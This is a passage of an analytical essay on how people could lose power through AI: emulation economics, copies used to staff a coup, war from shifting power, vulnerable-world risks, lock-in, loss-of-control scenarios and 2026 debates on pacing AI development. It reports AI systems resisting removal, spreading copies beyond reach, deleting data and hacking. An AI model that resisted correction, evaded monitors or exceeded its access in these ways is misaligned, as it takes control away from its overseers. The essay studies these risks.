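A person who needs $20,000 could still compete in the first row, so people might keep some specialities that need only a few workers. Hanson also thought cleaners would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies.

The running cost might not stay at $500 either. Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that people would keep making copies until the copies bid up the price of computing to meet the falling wage. The two might meet at $2,000, which would still be far too little for a person to live on.

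### Living on property

Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages collapsed. People who owned shares, including shares in the companies that lent to emulations, could stop working and still get richer. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 that grew at the same rate would become about $4 million in a year, but people with no savings would have nothing to invest. Hanson advised people to spread their investments and, if they could, to exchange part of their future wages for other assets. He thought politicians should help people who lost out by taxing emulations rather than banning them.

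Rich owners might still have little control. One of Hanson's examples is an emulation that runs about 260 times as fast as a person, so it would experience five years between weekly board meetings. As in Critch's stories, firms that waited for human approval would lose out to competitors that didn't. Emulations could therefore come to run banks, courts and ministries while people still owned much of the economy, and people would depend on the emulations to respect that ownership.

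Hanson gave several reasons to expect that they would, at least for a time. Short people could kill all the tall people and take their property, but they have tall friends, and they would worry that another group, such as blond people, would be next. He thought emulations would behave in much the same way if they lived, worked and traded among ordinary people. Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who obey the law, and they are safest if those neighbours rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

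Guive Assadi recently made a similar argument about AI in *The case for AI property rights*. He says the other US states could change the law and seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. But then everyone would have to worry that their own property would be seized next, and people would work and invest less.

This protection is weaker the more people own. Suppose that seizing people's property would disrupt trade enough to cost emulations 2% of all wealth. The emulations would lose by seizing it if people owned 1% of all wealth, but would gain a great deal if people owned 30%. People might therefore be in more danger early on, while they were still rich compared with the emulations, than later, when they owned very little.

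The cost of seizure could also be much lower than 2%. Short people have no clear reason to think a massacre would stop at tall people, but emulations could pass a law that applied only to people with biological bodies and so could never be used against an emulation. European settlers took land from Indigenous peoples while the settlers' own property stayed fairly secure. *The Age of Em* partly answers this by arguing that emulations will retire too, and will then be vulnerable in much the same way as people. That gives emulations a reason to protect the old and slow in general, though they could still treat their own retirees differently from humans.

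*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises another objection, that people could be unable to enforce their property rights against much more capable AIs. It compares this to mice being unable to enforce a law that requires a city's human residents to obey them. This problem seems less worrying for the first emulations, which would remember being human and might have living parents and children. It would apply more strongly to emulations that had lived through thousands of years of their own experience.

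Shulman also worried about what emulations would do when they faced death. In a 2008 essay that MinibearRex (2012) summarises in *"Evicting" brain emulations*, he pointed out that slightly better emulations would keep replacing older ones, which could then no longer pay for their computers. Emulations about to die would have little reason to respect the system, and they might be smarter, faster and more united than people. Hanson answers that a copy could agree to these terms before it was created. But the agreement is less convincing if investors chose the copy because it would agree to almost anything. Hanson also warned that very heavy taxes on emulations, or treating them as slaves, might provoke a revolt, so people without savings could not safely demand too much.

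### Copies that act as one

Someone who staffed a coup with emulations might need to find only one loyal person. Shulman describes how an organisation could test that person's emulation in staged situations, inspect its software, save it in a loyal state, and make billions of copies to staff an army, a civil service and a police force. A fresh copy of the saved state would replace each working copy after a short time, so none would have time to change its mind. The organisation could assign a separate copy to watch each of the other residents.

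Shulman calls a group of copies a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. Such a group could save the state of a worker at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times over, and that groups that did this could outcompete emulations that wanted to live.

Superorganisms could also take risks that no human army would accept. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the dead with new copies once it had seized the enemy's resources.

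The same abilities could help keep the peace. Two rival countries could each let the other's inspectors see everything, because the inspectors would afterwards return to an earlier saved version of themselves and remember no secrets. Shulman thought groups of copies might use methods like this to enforce treaties and prevent ruinous competition.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that maintaining shared aims has drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept returning to the same saved state would therefore innovate less. Contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits of cooperation without requiring shared aims. He expects emulations to form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but sees no reason for one to cover the world.

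Hanson's objection is probably right about companies, which have to adapt to many markets. It is weaker for a police force, because a ruler who wants orders obeyed may gladly accept officers who never learn anything new.

### Selecting and editing for obedience

Employers could get obedient workers by choosing whom to copy, without editing anyone. Suppose that companies emulate 1,000 people, and only one of them is willing to copy herself for very low pay. If the number of her copies doubles every month, after 20 months there will be about a million, making up 99.9% of all emulations. Hanson expected investors to speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

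An experimenter could take editing further by trying different drugs, lessons or even torture on identical copies, then keeping the most useful copy and deleting the rest. Hanson did not advocate this. He thought somebody would probably do it if it worked, but he suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary. He also warned that someone who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working.

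### Would people have lost power?

If emulations are people, power has passed from some people to others, much as it does from parents to children. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly treats emulations as just as human as anyone else. Caplan doubts that they would be conscious, but he still finds the scenario comforting for biological people. In another Econlib post, he says that emulations would dominate people no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. This comparison leaves out that human judges and police enforce shareholders' rights today, whereas emulations would enforce them in Hanson's world.

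Others would accept the first emulations as human but not their distant successors. Hanson expected selection to favour emulations that gave up leisure unless it made them more productive, had little interest in raising children, and thought of deletion as little worse than forgetting a party. Some living people come close to a few of these attitudes. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Selection among such people would produce an unusual but recognisably human population. Editing emulations is more worrying, because competition could force everyone to adopt changes that raised productivity but risked insanity or inhuman values. Shulman feared this might produce a population that earlier people and emulations would both consider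 worthless. He suggested choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since later ones would descend from them.

Biological people could lose their influence whether or not emulations count as human. If emulations do count, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's terms, but nearly everyone now alive would still have lost their say. Even people who agreed to be scanned might gain little. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen emulations could fill almost every job, and he told everyone else to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

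If every copy of an emulation could vote, an emulation in a town of 1,000 people could outvote everyone else by making 1,001 copies of itself. People would then lose control of the town without anyone breaking the law. If the town instead gave all the copies a single vote between them, people would keep their majority, but they would be governing a larger population that had almost no say.

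## Could people lose power through their own use of it?

People could use their power to destroy what it depends on, such as cities, farms, electricity grids and one another. Influence-seeking AI systems might exploit a war that caused this destruction, but people could lose their power this way even if every AI system did as it was told. In that case, nobody else would gain the power they lost, whereas on the other routes somebody or something else ends up with it.

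### Does more power bring more danger?

Flint's 2021 essay has a second argument, about people gaining power quickly. People have become far more powerful over the past few thousand years, and Flint argues that the risk of an existential catastrophe has also risen a great deal and now comes mostly from people. He leaves out risks from AI to avoid assuming what he is trying to show. If AI makes people much more powerful within years or decades, he expects the risk to rise again by default.

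Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth, social influence and the ability to remake the physical world. This would probably go badly for the teenager and for everyone else. It might go well if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser, or if it came with a wise genie that acted only in the teenager's interest. In 2021 Flint saw no sign that anyone was choosing the pace of AI that carefully. Companies were releasing AI systems as fast as supply and demand allowed, and he asked readers to imagine the world acquiring nuclear weapons in the same way.

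A commenter rejected the historical claim, arguing that only nuclear and biological weapons might have raised existential risk, and that nuclear weapons probably do not threaten human survival. That leaves one or two cases, too few to show a pattern, and how fast people developed the weapons doesn't seem to matter in either. The commenter added that most inventions make people safer, because they help survivors cope with disasters such as a meteor impact.

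Flint replied that the danger comes from risky technology in the hands of people who coordinate badly, and that the discoveries leading up to a dangerous weapon should count as dangerous too. The reader considered this circular. Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century work may have helped make AI possible, but it counts as a dangerous discovery only for someone who already believes that AI is dangerous. Flint answered that nobody would be here to discuss a past existential catastrophe, so people have to judge how close they have come to one and how badly they were coordinating at the time.

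The reader is right that history shows no trend. Flint's last point explains why there are no examples, but a lack of examples supports neither side. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also finds no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, although European inventions devastated Indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia.

The narrower claim that more destructive power would be dangerous today still holds, whatever happened in earlier centuries, because a few governments can already kill a large part of humanity and have no dependable way to settle their disputes. But this claim needs an explanation of why sensible people would use such power, and why a quick gain would be worse than a slow one. The comparison with a teenager doesn't help much here, because it attributes the danger to one person's poor judgement, and governments can end up at war even when their judgement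 is good.

### Why a fast gain can lead to war

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. If each side knows roughly who would win, they could divide the disputed land or money accordingly without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that neither side knows what the other would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one would have good reason to break it later.

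Suppose that states A and B share something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but each side loses 0.1 per period because of the war. Today each has a 0.5 chance of winning. From the second period on, B's chance will be 0.8.

If A fights now, it can expect 10 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 4.0. If A keeps the peace, B could let it have everything today, which is worth 1. But from the second period, B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 per period by fighting, so it would never settle for less than 0.7. That leaves A at most 0.3 in each of the nine later periods, for a total of at most 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. This is less than the 4.0 A can expect from fighting now, so A attacks.

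Neither state has made a mistake. As Fearon puts it, the declining state, A, fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than an attack by B. Both would do better by sharing equally for all ten periods, which would give each 5 instead of the 4 it can expect from war. But A knows that B would have every reason to break that agreement in the second period.

Several changes would make peace possible.

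| What changes | What A expects from fighting now | The most A can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| B shares some of its new strength, so its chance of winning rises only to 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| War costs each side 0.15 per period | 3.5 | 4.15 |
| B's chance rises to 0.65 in the second period and 0.8 in the third | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| B can bind itself to give A 0.4 in every later period | 4.0 | 4.6 |

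The fourth row shows why speed matters. B ends up just as strong, but it has an extra period to compensate A while A is still fairly strong. Delay alone is not enough, because if B's chance stayed at 0.5 for two periods and then jumped to 0.8, A would attack in the second period.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes the rule. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, what B can secure by fighting rises by 2.3, from 4.0 to 6.3, while peace would save only 2.0. Powell shows that the same rule explains wars in which striking first brings a large advantage, because a state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

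In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon points out that nobody could have enforced such a promise once Russia was stronger. He doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk war. He also notes that in earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which made an attack less tempting. The second row of the table works the same way.

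### Would states fight over AI?

A lead in AI could in theory shift power far more than the growth of an army could. If B were certain to win from the second period on without losses, it would have no reason to leave A anything, and peace would be worth at most 1 to A. A would then attack today unless war reduced its payoff by at least 0.4 per period.

The losses from a nuclear war would probably be greater than that. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear state escape retaliation by another. A country that can still destroy some of its attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. It also has many ways to preserve that ability. He concludes that the chance of a sudden, decisive advantage is too small to justify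 an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

This is a good argument against assuming that the winner of an AI race could rule the world. But A acts on its beliefs about B's future strength, which may be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They think the United States or China might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make this more likely.

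Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and think the threat of sabotage could deter such bids. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place this view at one extreme of a wide range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is.

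Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival. A public promise normally works because breaking it would damage a country's reputation, but that damage might be trivial compared with the gains from dominating the world. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office or change their minds. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own country overpower others. Other governments would still need a way to check that the AI would refuse.

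A rival doesn't need complete reassurance, though. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would misuse one. In the example, suppose A is unsure whether B will pull ahead, and will find out in the second period. If B offered the most generous terms it credibly could, A would attack only if it were at least 89% sure that B would pull ahead. That threshold would fall to 22% if B offered only enough to prevent a later war. So doubt makes war less likely, and it helps more when the stronger side would behave more generously.

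### Destructive power in many hands

Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. They wouldn't need a rational motive, and a threat of retaliation might not deter them.

Bostrom's paper examines this danger with a thought experiment that compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists studied the question. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Governments could have banned physics research, but somebody would eventually have worked out or leaked the secret.

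Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but a tiny fraction of a large population can still be many people. Suppose each person able to destroy one has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, independently of the others.

| People able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | The same, if police stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
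| 100 million | Almost certain | 63% |

Police who stop 99% of attempts to use a weapon protect people very well, but not if the number of people with the weapon grows a hundredfold. An AI system that replaced years of expert training could cause that much growth. The harm would also depend on the weapon. Destroying one city would not end civilisation, though destroying hundreds might, and a single release of a deadly enough disease could kill billions.

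Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would accept enormous destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

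A world could also be vulnerable without any terrorists. A new weapon might strongly favour whichever state struck first. Millions of people might each do a little damage that added up to a disaster, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. Scientists might also overlook a danger, as American scientists did in 1954, when a test bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15.

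Some protection is fairly easy to provide, such as background checks in certain laboratories and close monitoring of a few suppliers. General protection would require far more effective world government and policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. Whoever ran that surveillance would find it much easier to seize power. The case for accepting this risk is weak while nobody knows whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A narrower measure against a known danger seems much easier to justify.

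### When would people recover?

Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. Nearly seven billion would survive, and they would probably still control what remained.

If output halved and then grew by 3% a year, it would return to its old level in about 23 years. This assumes that survivors can still grow food, maintain order and teach the skills that industry needs. Recovery could take much longer if automated systems had done that work for decades and then failed, because few people would remember how to do it.

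A catastrophe would end human power for good if it killed everyone, or if it left survivors who could never rebuild. Less severe catastrophes could have the same effect if they kept happening. If output halved every 20 years and grew by 3% a year in between, each peak would be lower than the last, because output would have to double to recover and 20 years of growth would multiply it by only 1.8.

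In Bostrom's thought experiment, society might collapse until nobody could make the bombs. But people would remember or rediscover how, and the danger would return once they had rebuilt enough industry. To recover fully, they would also need a defence against the bombs or a way to stop people from using them.

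## What would make the loss permanent?

Survivors of a collapse would mostly have to rebuild what they had lost. If people lost power by one of the other routes, they would have to take it back from whoever or whatever held it by then, perhaps by switching off systems they had come to need. They would pass the point of no return when they could no longer take it back.

### When switching off becomes a disaster

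Suppose a country lets an AI system run the supply of food to its cities, which store enough for 30 days. At first, the people who used to do this work could take it over again within five days. But each year 10% of those who remember how to do it retire and nobody replaces them, so the handover would take proportionately longer. After 17 years it would take 30 days. From then on, people would go hungry if the government switched the system off.

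Nothing visible happens in the seventeenth year. Food arrives as usual, and the government still has the legal right to switch the system off. The date depends heavily on what the country does before then.

| What the country does | Years until switching off causes hunger |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| Stores food for 60 days | 24 |
| Trains enough people to halve the yearly loss of skills | 35 |
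| Trains a replacement for everyone who retires | It never does |

Even after 17 years, the country could still train new staff while the system keeps running, then gradually take the work back. Dependence and lost skills rule out a quick reversal, but the loss becomes permanent only if something also prevents a slow one.

People who profit from the system could prevent it from being switched off. Its owners would lose income, and customers might have to pay more for food. If pension funds held shares in the system, much of the public would also have a reason to keep it. These people could truthfully argue that switching it off would be dangerous, and the danger would grow every year it stayed on.

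The system could also be physically hard to remove. In Critch's scenario, the automated companies' factories are well defended by the time anyone wants to close them. Software may not need such defences, because it can run in many places at once. If copies are running in 50 data centres and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 50 is about 8%. A missed copy of an ordinary program would do no harm, but if the copy could pay for its own servers and spread again, the investigators might have to start over.

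### Power that preserves itself

A world past the point of no return could still change a great deal. The AI systems that had won might fight one another, or a dictator's heirs might quarrel and give people another chance. Under lock-in, even these chances disappear, because the new order can preserve itself for a very long time.

The idea that a society could stay stable for billions of years used to have little detailed argument behind it. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls an earlier discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and points readers to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later made the case at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

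Institutions have always changed, even when their founders wanted them to stay the same. Rulers die, their successors have other ideas, officials reinterpret old texts, and subjects rebel. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change.

Digital records don't have to decay, because computers can compare copies and repair the damaged ones. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs them every year by majority vote. The record is lost only if at least five copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 80 million, so the record has roughly a 99% chance of lasting a million years.

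The institution also needs somebody to carry out its goals. AI systems could do this without growing old. The institution could have them check one another and use earlier saved copies to restore any that had changed, as Shulman suggested for emulations. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

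Their claim is about what would be technically possible, and an institution could still fail in practice. The nine copies are safe only if they fail independently, and a war or a hacker could damage them all at once. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would have to keep its total yearly risk of failure below about one in ten million. Even with perfect records, people could disagree about what the goals mean, such as whether a rule that protects "citizens" covers emulations.

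The founders would also need AI that reliably kept the goals they gave it, and the evidence on alignment training suggests that nobody can yet make such AI or recognise it. An AI system that had seized power would face much the same problem whenever it built a successor. So lock-in for millions of years looks far from assured even if somebody wants it. But a regime could end far sooner than that and still outlast everyone now alive.

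The same methods could keep power in human hands until the end of the cosmos, the longest of Flint's durations. AI systems could, for example, enforce a ban on using AI to seize power long after the people who wrote it had died.

But a rule that nobody can change takes power away from later generations. If American lawmakers in 1800 had been able to make their laws permanent, slavery could never have been abolished. It would be safer to protect people's ability to change their minds, perhaps by guaranteeing elections. Somebody would still have to decide who could vote, and that decision would be hard to get right for all time.

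### How bad, and how hard to stop?

Governments also have to prepare for losses much smaller than these. For the Apollo Research guide, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They found 40, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

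| Degree | What it covers | Example | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | A coding agent deletes a database after being told to change nothing | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks staff out of critical infrastructure and resists removal | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Harm of the greatest possible severity that nobody can ever reverse | Human extinction | 4 |

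Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for extinction. Since none falls below the line, Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control.

The chart is less informative about permanence than it looks, because Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately and used the same cost figure for both severity and persistence. It therefore cannot show a scenario as severe but brief, or as mild but lasting. They also define persistence as the difficulty of stopping further harm, which they compare to halting a row of falling dominoes. That doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again, so people might be able to stop a loss of power and still never recover what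 they had lost.

The guide leaves out disempowerment, which its scale would not suit anyway. The people in Bales's case who live comfortably but have no say over most of civilisation might have a booming economy, so a measure based on economic damage would show nothing wrong.

Stix and colleagues' concept of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful here. In this state, an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. People could create this state by giving AI more access because doing so is useful or because their competitors do it. An AI system could also obtain the access for itself.

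The trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, in which a system with no wrong goal stops working as intended. In their example, users asked some early GPT models about a certain string of letters that was very rare in the training data, and the models explained the word "distribute" instead. This fault was harmless, but nobody had predicted it, and it had nothing to do with the models' goals. A similar fault in a system that ran a power grid could be disastrous, so solving alignment would not be enough to make a vulnerable society safe.

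Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a trigger will never occur. But we can learn little about how likely each path is by counting them. If a trigger has a 5% chance of occurring each year, one is almost certain within a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is only about 10%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the annual chance, and preparations that lowered it could make a loss of control much less likely.

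A malfunction should also be easier to contain than a system that is trying to keep its power, because it does not resist repair. That advantage would be smaller if the people who could repair it had retired, as in the food supply example. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI systems only the access they need. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, they recommend constant monitoring, limits on what AI can affect and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly, to prevent a trigger from doing harm for as long as society remains vulnerable.

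### How a warning can disappear

Small failures can show people that a system is dangerous while they can still change it. Stix and colleagues think some deviations could serve as "canaries in the coal mine". But this depends on how people respond to them.

Suppose a fault in a bank's AI system causes 100 small errors a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If engineers trace the errors to the fault and remove it, both problems go away. If they instead add a filter that catches the small errors, the 1% chance of a catastrophe remains. After a few years without visible errors, the managers decide the system is reliable and use it in ten times as many places. The chance of a catastrophe is now almost 10% a year, and nobody has seen a recent error that would make them doubt the decision.

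Fixing only small failures can be worse than leaving them visible, because the fixes can hide a wider fault. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on cases that resembled their tests. The model did better on the tests but behaved no better in separate audits. People cannot leave every small failure unfixed, but they can record the ones their filters catch, treat each as a sign of a wider fault, and wait for an explanation before they give the system more to do. Airlines learn from near misses this way. A duty to report only incidents that kill or injure somebody, like the loss-of-control rule in California's act, would leave most near misses unreported.

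Some losses may come without a clear warning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* distinguishes a decisive loss, which is quick and obvious, from an accumulative one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers a loss of control. Each step in an accumulative loss may look routine. Stix and colleagues warn that people may not be able to tell when they lost control, and could already be on a path to serious harm before any damage appears.

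The July 2026 incident, in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, was a highly visible warning, but it persuaded the heads of AI companies more than the political leaders who could make them all slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive cited it in a call for AI companies to slow down, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the call. But President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

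### Is anyone choosing the pace?

In 2021, Flint suggested a test of whether society can steer AI. If people were choosing the pace of AI carefully, the pace they chose would be unlikely to match exactly the one that supply and demand produced. The test is therefore to look for a gap between how fast companies release AI and how fast they would release it if only money mattered. Flint saw no gap. He added that finding one would not prove that anyone was steering well, because badly designed rules can also slow releases.

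The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the pace companies would have set if profit were their only motive. They also delay products for commercial reasons, such as faults that would drive customers away.

There are more signs of restraint now than in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, says that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted it, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.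 He called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. It is holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better filters against misuse.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons to doubt that this is much of a gap. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale in October, saying it was meant to protect its models from theft. A company that fears theft might delay purely for profit. Anthropic also released major new models in September and November, so the delay did not affect what it was selling at the time.

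WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. This is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a serious problem, because, as Tech Trenches points out, many index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic has arguably made a larger sacrifice before. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. That is better evidence of a gap than the new delay is, but one company's decisions are not the coordinated choice Flint was looking for.

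Many people who work at these companies think the means to make such a choice don't exist yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a 2026 letter from 1,224 of their employees. The employees describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse the letter.

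### How much time would the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of Anthropic's decisions and of a longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates.

| Measure | How much later AI reaches the stated ability |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
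| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, throughout the period of rapid progress | All AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days, starting in January 2027, after every improvement | All AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic can keep improving its methods during the delay and use them when training begins. A waiting period affects the feedback loop, since a company that waits 14 days always does its research with AI that is two weeks out of date. All the estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were several times higher, safety researchers would gain little extra time.

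OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different approach in November. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models can be, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. This is closer to what Flint asked for, because the pace would depend on people's readiness. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. This loss is often expressed as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

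*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers this much better than limiting computing power, because much of the recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. Anthropic's figures support the point. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in California's act if the state counts operations in the same way.

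Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed a shared measure, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

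| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. As with the automated police agency, pressure on one measure moves effort elsewhere.

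The objection is convincing against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements, so the two companies are closer than they might seem. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next. He also accepts that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That could make OpenAI's conditions on monitoring very hard to meet. Companies would then have to either wait a long time or weaken the conditions, and a voluntary scheme would not stop them from weakening them.

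Lifland wants to go much further than either company. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the race with China allowed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, also pushes its rivals to race.

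Lifland and Amodei both want to avoid a loss that people could not reverse. Lifland fears AI that nobody can correct, and Amodei fears a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Uncertainty about alignment favours Lifland's view, because people can end a pause whenever they choose but could not undo an AI takeover. But this holds only if China pauses too, or is far enough behind for the pause to be safe. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could not verify a pause, but it would let the two governments share warnings.

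## How do the routes compare, and which do researchers expect?

Lifland fears that people could lose power to AI, and Amodei fears that they could lose it to a dictator. These losses would happen in different ways and call for different precautions. The table compares them with the other main routes. "Aligned AI" here means AI that does what its operator wants.

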